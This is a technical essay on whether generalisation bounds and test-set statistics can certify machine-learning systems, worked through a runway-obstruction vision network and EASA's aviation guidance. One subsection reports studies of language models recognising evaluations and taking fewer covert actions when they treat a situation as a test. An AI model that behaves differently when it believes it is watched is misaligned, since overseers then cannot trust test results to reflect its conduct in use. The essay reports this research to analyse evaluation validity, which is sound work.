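Some developers test a network and then retrain it on all the data, including the test images. The retrained network is probably better, but the limit applies only to the network they tested. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, does not solve this problem, and Langford found only weak general guarantees for it.

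### Choosing among networks with the test set

If the developers test 100 finished networks on the held-out images and keep the best, the union bound divides the permitted failure probability equally among them, so each gets a hundredth. Showing that the chosen network meets the runway requirement then takes about 7,600 images without an error, instead of 3,000. With 20,000 images, the network may make at most 6 errors instead of 12.

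The number of error-free images needed rises slowly with the number of candidate models, and choosing among a million would take about 16,800. No extra images are needed if the developers choose a model using other data and test only that one.

*Generalization in Deep Learning* gives a more optimistic calculation. With 10,000 held-out images and 90% confidence, its formula adds 6.94 percentage points to the observed error in the worst case, even for a billion candidate networks. In a favourable case it adds 0.49 points. That case assumes that each candidate's errors have a variance of at most 0.0025, which for a reasonably accurate network means a true error of at most about 0.25%. An applicant would have to know this about every candidate before running the test, and this is close to what the test is supposed to establish.

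The calculation for 100 networks also assumes that all of them exist before anyone sees a test result. Developers more often test a network, change it in response to the score and test again. *Generalization in Deep Learning* points out that the count must then include every model they could have reached this way, even if they tested only a few.

The number of possible networks grows very fast with each round of testing. A score on 20,000 images has 20,001 possible values, and each could lead the developers to a different next network. After 100 rounds, the natural logarithm of the number of possible networks is about 990. With that many possible networks, an error-free result on the 20,000 images would limit the true error only to about 5%.

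*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that the danger is real and not just a weakness of the proof. It describes an attack on competition rankings in which someone submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. On a test of 20,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of 1,000 random submissions would score about 51%, but the vote would score about 55%. With 10,000 submissions the vote would score about 65%, though it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

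Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence in *The reusable holdout*. A program keeps the test data and compares each model's score on them with its training score. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, so the developers learn almost nothing about the test data. Otherwise it returns the test score with random noise added. Blum and Hardt's own defence publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

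These defences suit competitions better than strict safety requirements. For 100 rounds on 20,000 images, Blum and Hardt's guarantee would have an error of about 9 percentage points if its unspecified constant were 1, compared with the runway requirement of 0.1%.

A regulator could do better by keeping the images secret and telling the developers only whether a network passed. If the developers stop at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so the answers cannot help them choose between networks. Allowing ten attempts then requires as many test images as choosing among ten networks fixed in advance, which is about 5,300 if a network must make no errors to pass.

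Held-out testing works as a bound only if the regulator knows about every attempt. Suppose a network has a true error rate of 0.1%, and its developers test it repeatedly, each time on a fresh set of 3,000 images, and report only an error-free result. They have a 40% chance of getting one within ten attempts.

### How much harm reuse has done in practice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether years of reuse had made the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images a less reliable measure of accuracy. They collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

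Reuse did not seem to be the cause. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test images, later models should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones, but they improved more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. This is reassuring about reuse, but a careful attempt to repeat the data collection still changed the error by far more than most safety requirements allow.

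In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Competitors could see their scores on one set of test data throughout a contest, while a second set, used once, decided the winners. The two sets of scores usually agreed well, and Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

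Neither study is strong evidence for the runway network. The models in them typically had error rates of several per cent or more, so an optimistic bias of 0.05 percentage points would have been too small to notice, yet it is half of the runway allowance. The researchers and competitors were also mostly trying to build good models, whereas an applicant close to the limit has a financial reason to keep testing models until one passes.

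More recent evidence concerns selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of 27 would not by itself be a serious problem for a test-set bound, because about 6,300 error-free cases would be enough to allow for the selection. But a regulator who sees only the winner cannot make this correction without knowing how many variants were tested.

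### Failures too rare to test for

Many safety requirements limit failures per hour of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of no failures in t hours is exp(−λt), so the rule of three applies to hours as it did to images. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the applicant needs 3/λ hours without a failure.

Aviation authorities usually take one in a billion flight hours as the target rate for failures that would destroy an aircraft. Demonstrating that rate by testing takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the test would still last 34 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and any change to the system would arguably restart the count.

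In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made the general argument that statistical testing cannot establish such rates, either for a single program or for several that back each other up.

A backup checker could reduce the testing needed if its failures are independent of the network's. If each misses 1 obstruction in 1,000, both would then miss the same obstruction only once in a million cases, and the developers could demonstrate each individual rate with about 3,000 error-free cases. But Butler and Finelli objected that independence is itself an assumption, and testing the pair directly would take about 3 million cases.

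An experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986 had already given evidence against the assumption of independence. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two vision systems that learned from similar photographs could easily make the same mistakes.

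Language models accumulate cases faster than aircraft do. A service that answers 10 million requests a day would reach 3 billion in 300 days. But most of this evidence arrives only after approval, and someone has to judge whether each reply was harmful.

### Whether any generalisation bound escapes this arithmetic

Training-set bounds that must hold for every possible distribution cannot establish lower error rates than a test could, even though they cover images that nobody has tested. This follows from a simple argument.

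The argument again compares two worlds. In the first, the runway network never makes a mistake. The second is the same except that one image in a million shows an unusual vehicle that the network always misses. If the developers collect 100,000 images in the second world, there is a 90% chance that none shows the vehicle. Their images, and therefore the value of any bound, would then be the same as in the first world. So if a theorem always gave a limit below one in a million in the first world, its limit would be false at least 90% of the time in the second, when it is allowed to be false at most 5% of the time.

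The chance that n images contain no example of a situation with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. Until this chance falls to about δ, no theorem can rule out failure in that situation with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this requires about 3/p images (the rule of three). This minimum applies to VC, PAC-Bayes and compression bounds alike. An error-free test already reaches it, so a training-set bound could at best save the developers from collecting separate test images.

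To claim a failure rate below the bound that held-out testing gives, the developers need knowledge that does not come from the sample. This could be a strong belief about the system before testing starts. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, should give it only about a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. To be confident in a rate of one in a billion after a few thousand hours, the observer must have been nearly confident before the test began.

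Formal verification provides knowledge that is easier to inspect. It uses software to prove that a network gives the same answer for every input in some region, typically all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) combines such proofs with a test-set bound. It assumes that the network makes no errors in the region and that the developers know the probability that an image falls inside it.

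Walker and Lomuscio's formula improves Hoeffding's inequality only a little. For 20,000 images and 95% confidence, it reduces the added term from 0.87 to 0.63 percentage points if the verified region covers 90% of images. If the region covered every image, so that errors were impossible, the formula would still add 0.61 points. They acknowledge that it is not optimal in this case. An error-free test on the same 20,000 images would give an exact binomial upper limit of 0.015% on the error rate without any verification.

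Proofs could still reduce the number of images the developers have to label. If the region covered 90% of images, 300 error-free images from outside it would limit the error there to 1% and the total error to 0.1%. Unless the developers could collect images from outside the region directly, they would have to draw about 3,000 images to find those 300, but they would only have to label the 300.

If the region covered 99.9% of images, the developers would not have to test for errors, but they would have to show that it covers that many. Doing so from a sample takes about 3,000 images that all fall inside the region. Showing that at most one image in a billion falls outside it takes 3 billion. The images don't need labels, but the developers need as many as before. Current methods are also far from such coverage, because they mostly verify small neighbourhoods around individual photographs,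 and a new photograph of a runway would hardly ever fall inside one.

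## Why a valid bound can fail in operation

Training-set and test-set bounds both assume that the images are independent and that they come from the distribution the system will meet in use. If either assumption is false, a correctly computed bound can be far below the network's error rate on a working aircraft. Even a true bound limits only the average error, which can be low while a serious danger remains.

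### Images from the same approach

The 20,000 held-out runway images come from 200 landing approaches, 100 images each. Suppose a network that misjudges one image of an approach misjudges them all. The test then consists of only 200 trials. If no approach failed, the exact binomial limit on the error rate is about 1.5% for approaches, and therefore for images, which is fifteen times the requirement. Showing a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 approaches without an error.

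The developers can get a valid limit without knowing how the errors cluster by treating each approach's share of wrong images as one number between 0 and 1. If the 200 approaches are independent, the kl form of the test-set bound works for these numbers as well as for single errors. With the 12 errors from the earlier test, it limits the true error to about 1.75%, however the errors were spread over the approaches, compared with 0.097% when the images were treated as independent.

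Survey statisticians use a formula for the cases in between. If each approach has m images, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two images from the same approach, the n images are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of images | Approximate limit after an error-free test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 10,050 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 1,835 | 0.16% |
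| 0.5 | 396 | 0.75% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% |

Even an error-free test meets the requirement only if ρ is below about 0.06. The developers can estimate ρ only from errors, but a good network makes few of them, and an error-free test gives no information about ρ.

Measurements from a real landing system suggest that the correlation is substantial. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe a camera system that the Swiss company Daedalean studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its network locates the runway in each image, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from that. The network's errors stayed correlated for about 3 seconds on average. A 70-second approach would then contain about 23 uncorrelated moments, and 200 approaches about 4,700, which would be just enough for an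 error-free test to meet the runway requirement.

This estimate is probably too generous, because the formula first subtracts the average error of each approach. This removes any error that persists through a whole approach, which is the kind that most reduces the effective sample size. Balduzzi and colleagues found such an error at one runway in their validation data, where the network was consistently biased, most likely for lack of training data. They left that runway out when they computed their example of a generalisation guarantee. They disclosed this, and the example was only an illustration, but the resulting guarantee does not cover runways like that one.

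Their example also shows how easily n can be inflated. It assumed a million test images, which they estimated would take 46 hours of flight at 6 images per second or 9 hours at 30. They noted that the faster rate gives less diverse images, but the formula gives the same guarantee for both. If errors stay correlated for 3 seconds, the guaranteed intervals should be about four times as wide at 6 images per second and more than nine times as wide at 30.

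Training-set bounds are weakened just as much. If the 100,000 training images also come 100 to an approach, they represent only 1,000 independent approaches. The budget of 91 nats in the PAC-Bayes calculation then drops to zero, and no network could be certified at 0.1%, even one that training had not moved from its prior. Theorems for dependent data generally replace n with a smaller effective number, so they don't recover the lost precision.

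Approaches may not be independent either. If the developers flew all 200 approaches at ten airports, and the network fails at some airports because of their surroundings, the test has a sample size of ten for that kind of failure. Success at all ten would only show that the network fails at no more than 26% of airports. An applicant therefore has to choose and justify the independent unit before computing any limit.

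### When the conditions change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions the data were drawn from and the conditions in use. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), states that performance on unseen data can be guaranteed only if the inputs in use come from the same conditions as the data.

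The *total variation distance* measures the size of a shift. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. "The network errs" is such an event, so

error in use ≤ certified error + total variation distance.

The same inequality holds for the average of any loss between 0 and 1. Suppose 1% of operation lies outside the conditions the developers sampled, and the rest matches the sample exactly. The distance is then at most 0.01, and a certified error of 0.001 becomes a limit of about 0.011. The network might do perfectly well in the new conditions, but it might also be wrong every time, and the data cannot rule that out. After the test with 12 errors, the runway network's limit of 0.097% leaves room for a shift of only 0.003 percentage points, or about 3 images in 100,000.

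The inequality is pessimistic when the conditions stay the same and only their frequencies change. In the earlier example, the share of images with low sun rises from 2% to 10%. The total variation distance is therefore 8 percentage points and the limit is about 8%, but the true error only rises from 0.07% to about 0.15%. A better limit multiplies the original error by the largest ratio by which any condition becomes more common. That ratio is 5 here, so the limit is about 0.35%. If the developers have measured the error in each condition, they can recalculate the average with the new shares. But neither method works for a condition that is missing from the sample, because its ratio is infinite and its error is unmeasured.

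A monitor that recognises unfamiliar images and switches the system off can reduce the danger. If 1% of images are unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95% of them, only 0.05% get through, and the limit falls from about 1.1% to 0.15%. The 95% is hard to establish because doing so requires a representative sample of images that nobody anticipated. Balduzzi and colleagues built such a monitor, and it clearly separated ordinary runway images from unfamiliar ones. However, the unfamiliar images were all false detections that an earlier stage of the system had made in flight, so a regulator cannot infer from this result how the monitor would respond to smoke or a dirty lens.

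### Bounds for a new domain

Total variation counts every difference between two distributions, including differences that have no effect on the network. Ben-David and colleagues tried to count only the relevant ones in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Their theorem applies to every model in a chosen class:

error in use ≤ error on the sampled distribution + ½d + λ.

Two models in the class can disagree at different rates on the sampled distribution and in use. The term ½d is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models. The term λ is the smallest sum of error on the sampled distribution and error in use that any single model in the class can achieve.

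The proof takes three steps, starting from the model h* that achieves this smallest total:

1. In use, the developers' network can err only where h* errs or where the two disagree.
2. Their rate of disagreement in use is at most ½d higher than on the sampled distribution.
3. On the sampled distribution they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors.

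Adding these up gives the bound. The developers can measure the first term, the error on the sampled distribution, with an ordinary test.

The developers can in principle estimate ½d from unlabelled images, but this fails for large networks. They would search for two networks that disagree on as many operational images and as few test images as possible. This amounts to training a network to label each image "operation" or "test". Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can fit random labels, so the search would probably succeed completely even if both sets came from the same distribution. The estimate would then be 1 and the bound vacuous. A simpler class of models gives a better estimate, but the theorem then covers only models in that class.

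The developers cannot measure λ without correct labels from operation. Suppose the authorities change the rules so that equipment parked beside a runway now counts as blocking it. The images look the same, so unlabelled data show no shift, but some of the correct answers have changed and λ has increased. If the developers had enough labelled images from operation to estimate λ, they could test the network on those images directly and would not need the theorem. The bound helps explain when a model can transfer to new conditions, but its numerical value is much less useful in an application for approval.

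### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The developers take labelled images not used in training and give each a score that is high if the network put little weight on the correct answer. They then choose a threshold that only a share α of the scores exceed, with a small correction for sample size. For a new image, the system scores each possible answer in the same way and returns those at or below the threshold.

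The guarantee requires the new image to be *exchangeable* with the n others, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the others, so the prediction set misses the correct answer with probability at most α. For the runway network, the set could contain "clear", "blocked" or both, and the crew would go around unless it contained only "clear".

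This probability averages over the draw of both the n images and the new one. With α = 0.001, the method needs at least 999 images. But with exactly 999, there is a 37% chance that the finished system misses the right answer more often than 1 time in 1,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 images, the same number as the rule of three. The guarantee also averages over clear and blocked runways, so the program that always answers "clear" would satisfy it. The developers can calibrate separately on blocked runways, but then they need at least 999 images of blocked runways.

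Later research relaxes the assumption of exchangeability, but each method has a drawback. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) restored the guarantee when only the frequencies of different images change, provided the ratio of new to old frequencies is known. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber et al., 2023) bounds the loss of reliability under more general shifts in terms of total variation distances. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei et al., 2025) allows every score to change slightly and a fixed share of them to change arbitrarily. If that share is 1% and α is 0.1%, the method has to return both answers every time, which would prevent every landing.

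Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a method that needs no assumption about the shift. It raises the threshold after each miss and lowers it slightly after each success, which keeps the long-run share of misses near the target α. This could suit a delivery forecast, where the actual delivery time is soon known and a few bad days are tolerable. For landings, the guarantee could hold despite a run of misses, as long as better results followed.

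### Systems that can recognise a test

Language models can cause a shift of their own if they recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline.

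The score is the chance that the model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real transcript. A score of 0.83 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.42 between the two kinds of transcript. At that distance, a model certified to give harmful replies 0.1% of the time could give them about 42% of the time in use. That is a worst case, because a model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one. But *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports causal evidence that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test.

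A valid bound can fail in operation because it assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution, which may not be true. If the test prompts were a random sample of real requests, a model could not distinguish the two, and its average behaviour would be the same on both. Developers of a chat service can draw such a sample from past traffic, subject to privacy constraints. Tests are harder to disguise for agents, which are models that take actions such as running programs or sending messages, because the test environment must also respond as the real one would. Collecting more transcripts of the same artificial tests tightens the bound but does not make it more relevant to operation.

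### Averages and dangerous cases

Even with independent data and no shift, a limit on the average error allows errors to be concentrated in a small share of cases. The runway network could be wrong on every image at one airport and still meet its requirement if that airport handled fewer than 1 in 1,000 landings.

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues raise this problem for aircraft inspection in *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024). Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out MLEAP, a two-year research project for EASA on how to approve machine learning. One of its test cases was a system that looks for dents and lightning damage, with a target accuracy of 95%. Galibert and colleagues ask what 95% means and how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed. If 5% of the damage came from lightning, a system that found every dent and missed every lightning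 strike would reach the target.

Separate limits for each group of cases would expose such a failure, but they multiply the data required. To show an error rate of at most 0.1% in each of 20 groups, with 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold, the developers need about 6,000 independent error-free images per group, or 120,000 in total. The groups also have to separate the cases that fail from the rest. A developer who splits the data by airport and season will not notice a network that fails on one colour of vehicle.

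Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, note that hardware has different failure probabilities at different temperatures. They suggest that operating conditions could be treated similarly, with a separate distribution or even a separate model for each context, such as driving on a Californian highway or in an old Italian city. This would help with known contexts, but the system would need a reliable way to recognise which one it is in.

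A bound on average error cannot show that no input will ever cause a fatal error. This limit is most obvious when someone is trying to cause one. A true error of 0.1% is the probability of a wrong answer on a naturally occurring image. An attacker who finds one pattern of lights that misleads the system can produce it at every landing, however rarely it occurs naturally.

### From errors per image to hazards per flight hour

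Aviation requirements usually concern hazards per flight hour, so the applicant has to convert the network's error rate to that unit. In a vision paper, Kaindl and Kramer propose using a generalisation bound for the network's contribution to the probability of a hazard, which must stay below a *tolerable hazard rate*, but they do not work through a case. For the runway network, the hazard is a landing on a blocked runway, and a simple calculation multiplies four numbers. The values below are invented.

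| Quantity | Crew and network fail independently | Crew and network fail in the same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches per flight hour | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the runway is blocked | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the network misses the obstruction throughout the approach | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that the crew then miss it too | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Landings on a blocked runway per billion flight hours | 5 | 250 |

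This calculation uses the share of blocked-runway approaches on which the network misses the obstruction, not the error rate over all images. To limit that share to 1 in 100, the applicant needs about 300 such approaches without a miss. Confidence also falls when the factors are multiplied. If three of them are upper limits that each hold with 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 85% confidence for their product.

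The last factor makes a fiftyfold difference in the table, and a bound on the network's error gives no information about it. Fog and low sun affect the crew's eyes as well as the camera, so the two are likely to fail together. A system that works on a different physical principle complements the camera better. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a design in which the camera supplements satellite navigation and the radio signals of an instrument landing system. Conventional software follows the runway's corners from frame to frame and checks that their geometry makes sense. Radio guidance does not depend on sunlight, but it cannot detect obstructions such as a vehicle on the runway, so it can back up the camera only for finding the runway.

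Correlation also weakens the rule that waits for several frames to agree. When errors persist for about 3 seconds, three frames taken a tenth of a second apart provide little more evidence than one. Balduzzi and colleagues found this persistence but treated errors as uncorrelated between frames when they simulated the filter that smooths the position estimates. This makes the filter look better than it is, and they acknowledged that a complete analysis should account for correlation.

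They also averaged the outputs of several networks with the same design but different random starting weights. This method assumes that the networks make dissimilar errors, an assumption that Balduzzi and colleagues write a complete assessment should study and justify. If a runway type is missing from the training data, none of the networks has learned from it, so they may all make similar errors on it.

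The severity of an error depends on the system around the network. In Balduzzi and colleagues' hazard analysis, wrong guidance without a warning is a "major" failure when a pilot uses the system for advice in good daylight, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the approach. The same failure is "catastrophic" when the system lands the aircraft by itself with no independent monitor. The same certified error rate could therefore be acceptable for the first use but far too high for the second.

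Some failures do not involve the network. On one test flight, the system gave slightly inaccurate guidance because its database contained wrong information about the runway. A generalisation bound covers neither this kind of fault nor a broken camera, so an applicant has to add the probabilities of such faults to the total failure probability.

### What an ODD and a representativeness check can support

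The operational design domain (ODD) is supposed to connect the distribution the theorem assumes to the one the system encounters in operation. EASA uses "ODD" for the machine-learning component and calls the conditions for the whole system its operational domain. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, the component's ODD must be more detailed, because developers use it to set requirements for the data and check the data against them. The ODD also specifies what the component should do with inputs from outside the domain. This makes explicit the assumption that the two distributions match, so a regulator can question it.

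*LARD 2.0* (2026) finds that studies of vision-based landing typically use proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describe their ODD or the design of their datasets in detail. Nobody outside the project can tell which distribution an error rate from such a study applies to.

Regulators call a dataset *complete* if it covers all the conditions in the ODD, and *representative* if it also contains them in the right proportions. In a simple check for completeness, Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position parameters into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 combinations, and found data in about 700. Most of the empty combinations were positions too dangerous to fly just to collect images. The result depends partly on how many intervals the applicant chooses. Coverage looks better with fewer intervals, and with a single interval per parameter it is 100% by definition.

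The data cover 70% of the parameter combinations but probably much more than 70% of operation, because most flights stay close to the normal path, where the data were dense. The empty combinations may account for a larger share of the risk than of operation, since an aircraft that is badly out of position needs correct guidance more. Balduzzi and colleagues also checked other parameters and found too few images in poor weather, over deserts and on runways wider than 50 metres. They dismissed one gap, the sun more than 70 degrees above the horizon, because a higher sun would affect the camera in much the same way as one at 70 degrees. That sounds reasonable, but it is an engineering judgement that no theorem can replace.

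Galibert and colleagues investigated such checks more widely. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, reviewed over 80 references, and tried the most promising methods on small datasets before applying them to aviation cases. The methods gave useful results for images and tables of numbers, but not for recorded speech. Classification systems are reasonably well covered, but systems that transcribe speech are much less so.

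None of the tested methods could isolate even a subset of the factors. Most tools measure something related, such as how similar the samples are to one another, and an expert then has to interpret the result. The report describes this information as "fuzzy" but valuable for organising an assessment. It recommends combining evidence from the ODD, which specifies in advance what data to collect, with evidence from the trained model, whose errors can reveal what is missing.

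Galibert and colleagues argue that an objective estimate requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena. For the runway, this means knowing how often every kind of weather, light and obstruction occurs, which is much of what the data were meant to reveal. A check can show that a dataset lacks snow, but not that its total variation distance from operation is below 0.0005, a limit as strict as the runway requirement would need.

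Galibert and colleagues also describe a trade-off between representativeness and coverage. The network will not learn rare cases unless developers include them more often than they occur, but doing so changes the distribution. Kaindl and Kramer make the same point about their proposal to keep adding "edge cases" until the bound is low enough. The runway developers could enrich the training images and keep the test images representative, but then only the test-set bound would remain valid. A representative test set will also contain very few of the rare cases, so those cases need a separate test.

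The developers could check part of the distribution before approval by putting cameras on ordinary flights, with the network disconnected from the controls. Suppose they allow 0.05% for errors in familiar conditions and 0.05% for unfamiliar conditions, and split the failure probability equally between the two. They would need about 7,400 independent approaches on which every image falls within the conditions they sampled, and about as many labelled approaches without an error. The first set needs no labels for obstructions, but someone has to record the weather, light and position for each approach. The check would still cover only the conditions on the developers' list.

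## What regulators ask for

EASA explicitly asks applicants for generalisation bounds in its guidance, although it doubts that theory can yet give useful ones for large networks. Regulators of medical devices, cars and nuclear plants rely mainly on test results and on scrutiny of how the developers worked. For general-purpose AI models, the laws described below require developers to assess and disclose risks, but no authority has to approve the model first.

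### How bounds entered aviation guidance

In March 2020, EASA and Daedalean published a joint report that examined neural networks in aviation through a specific use case. EASA called the report a first major step in defining *learning assurance*, a process meant to give enough confidence that a trained system performs its intended function.

The report also introduced a W-shaped development process. Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from general to detailed requirements, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. This fails for a trained network because nobody writes detailed requirements for 25 million parameters, so the W adds a second V for the learning. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), the follow-up report that Cima and colleagues reissued in 2024, shows the steps in this second V: managing the data,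 preparing and running the training, verifying the result, and then converting the network into the version that will run on the aircraft and verifying that version.

The 2020 report examined generalisation bounds, among other tools. EASA later concluded from the report's analysis that bounds for large models are often too large unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data.

EASA kept the idea anyway, because learning assurance needs something to replace the line-by-line checking of ordinary software. EASA wrote in its first draft guidance, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), that the main challenge was to guarantee that training on sampled data would generalise adequately to "unseen operational data". Issue 01 of the Concept Paper followed in December 2021 and was limited to Level 1 systems, which assist a person. EASA also commissioned the MLEAP project to study the open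 problems. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023), the slides for a stakeholder meeting, still gave "quantifiable guarantees" of generalisation as an aim.

### The objectives in Issue 02

Issue 02, published in March 2024, extends the guidance to Level 2 systems, which cooperate with people and can act automatically under their oversight. Under objective LM-04, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", and under LM-14 should then verify these "anticipated" bounds on the test data.

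The timing of LM-04 makes it hard to meet. EASA places it in the stage that prepares for training, before a trained network exists. Developers can then compute only bounds that depend on the class of models and the amount of data, such as the VC bound, which came to 118 percentage points for the runway network. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds are much tighter, but their main term depends on the result of training, so developers know it only afterwards.

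EASA illustrates LM-04 with a VC formula that omits a term in the standard theorem, and the omission matters for large networks. With 100,000 images and a VC dimension of 25 million, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. With 12.5 million images, it limits the gap to 0.05 percentage points, which cannot be right for a class that can fit any labels on that many images. EASA probably meant the formula as a sketch, but an applicant who copied it could appear to meet the runway requirement.

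EASA does not expect applicants to rely on such formulas yet. It mentions model compression as a way to get stronger bounds and does not rule out applicants using sharper ones "in a foreseeable future". For now, it points them to bounds obtained in the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity. But EASA notes that these require a large test set in addition to the training data. The runway developers could therefore offer their test-set bound of 0.097% under LM-04, if they could defend treating the 20,000 images as independent.

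The check in LM-14 is hard to make informative, whichever bound the developers choose. A theoretical limit of 40% would be consistent with almost every test result, and checking a test-set bound against the same test set is circular. The check is informative only when the bound comes from other data and is about as small as the requirement.

Testing a network on independent data may not settle whether a generalisation bound holds. Suppose the developers claim from the training data that the true error is at most 0.1%, and then test the network on 20,000 independent images. If it makes 12 errors or fewer, the test confirms the claim at 95% confidence, but also makes the training-set bound unnecessary. If it makes 29 or more, the test refutes the claim at the same confidence. Anything from 13 to 28 errors is inconclusive. EASA's anticipated means of compliance for LM-14 only requires the applicant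 to record evidence that the bounds are valid, so the applicant and EASA would have to agree beforehand on how to treat an inconclusive result.

Under a related objective, LM-09, an applicant who tests the network with different metrics from those in the LM-04 bound should explain the difference. This prevents the applicant from substituting a bound on the overall error rate for a limit on missed obstructions without explanation.

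### Conditions on the test data

Since EASA accepts test-based bounds for now, its conditions on test data largely determine how much the resulting number is worth. For safety-related applications, the applicant should choose the test set independently of the training and validation data, and the sets should have no data point in common. More critical applications should meet stricter conditions. EASA would ideally like real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the edge of the flight envelope or beyond it. (As with staged obstructions, the developers should report results on the synthetic images separately.)

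EASA also warns that if developers change the data or the training in response to a poor test result, they may invalidate the test set and need a new one.

Two datasets can have no data points in common and still be statistically dependent. Developers could put one frame in the training set and the next, almost identical frame in the test set, which would make the network look better than it is. Applicants to EASA can prevent this through their data quality requirements, which they write themselves and should use to check that their sets are independent. The runway developers could require all images from one approach, or one airport, to go into the same set.

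Issue 02 also states that EASA will not, at this stage, accept systems that continue to learn in service. This restriction suits generalisation bounds, because a test-set bound covers one fixed network and no longer applies once the network's parameters change.

The other restriction concerns *unsupervised learning*, in which a system looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA expects applicants to find LM-04 and LM-14 harder to meet for these systems. Partly for this reason, its guidance covers them only in components of low criticality, which for aircraft means level D on a scale from A (most critical) to E. So the lack of good evidence on generalisation has already narrowed the range of systems the guidance covers.

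### What the MLEAP project found

In Issue 02, EASA wrote that it expected MLEAP's results to refine the means of compliance for both LM-04 and LM-14. The project's final report, *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues), appeared two months later, and its executive summary gives a mixed assessment of bounds.

The project team updated the 2020 report's classification of bounds and tried several of the bounds, first on very small models and datasets, then on the project's aviation cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The bounds behaved differently depending on the network's architecture, so the team could not easily generalise from one method's results.

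Belkacem and colleagues report that the bounds on the generalisation gap can be precise for moderately sized networks, which gives some confidence that such a network will go on behaving as it did on the test data. The computed bounds were inconclusive for deep networks, and the runway network, with 25 million parameters, is much more like these.

Misunderstanding generalisation bounds is on their list of common mistakes because some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who compared several networks and chose the one that scored best on such a measure could be choosing the one that generalises worst. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, for example, norm-based bounds grew while the networks' errors fell.

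Belkacem and colleagues also found a wide gap between good experimental scores and good performance in an industrial system. They point out that bounds depend on assumptions about data quality, and recommend supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulated scenarios, conformal prediction and error analysis. Several of these methods also need representative data, so they share the weakness they are meant to offset.

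The summary carries a disclaimer that its findings are not EASA's own opinion. EASA had hoped that MLEAP would show applicants how to meet LM-04, but for deep networks the project mainly found evidence that the bounds it tried could not satisfy LM-04.

### Draft guidance and binding rules

None of the objectives described so far is law. In EU aviation, regulations and their implementing rules are binding. Below them are *acceptable means of compliance*, which an applicant may follow or replace with something equally good. The Concept Papers precede both and preview what EASA may later require. EASA can refer to them in an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the applicant and EASA will deal with an issue. But EASA states that the information in Issue 02 does not guarantee that a system will be approved.

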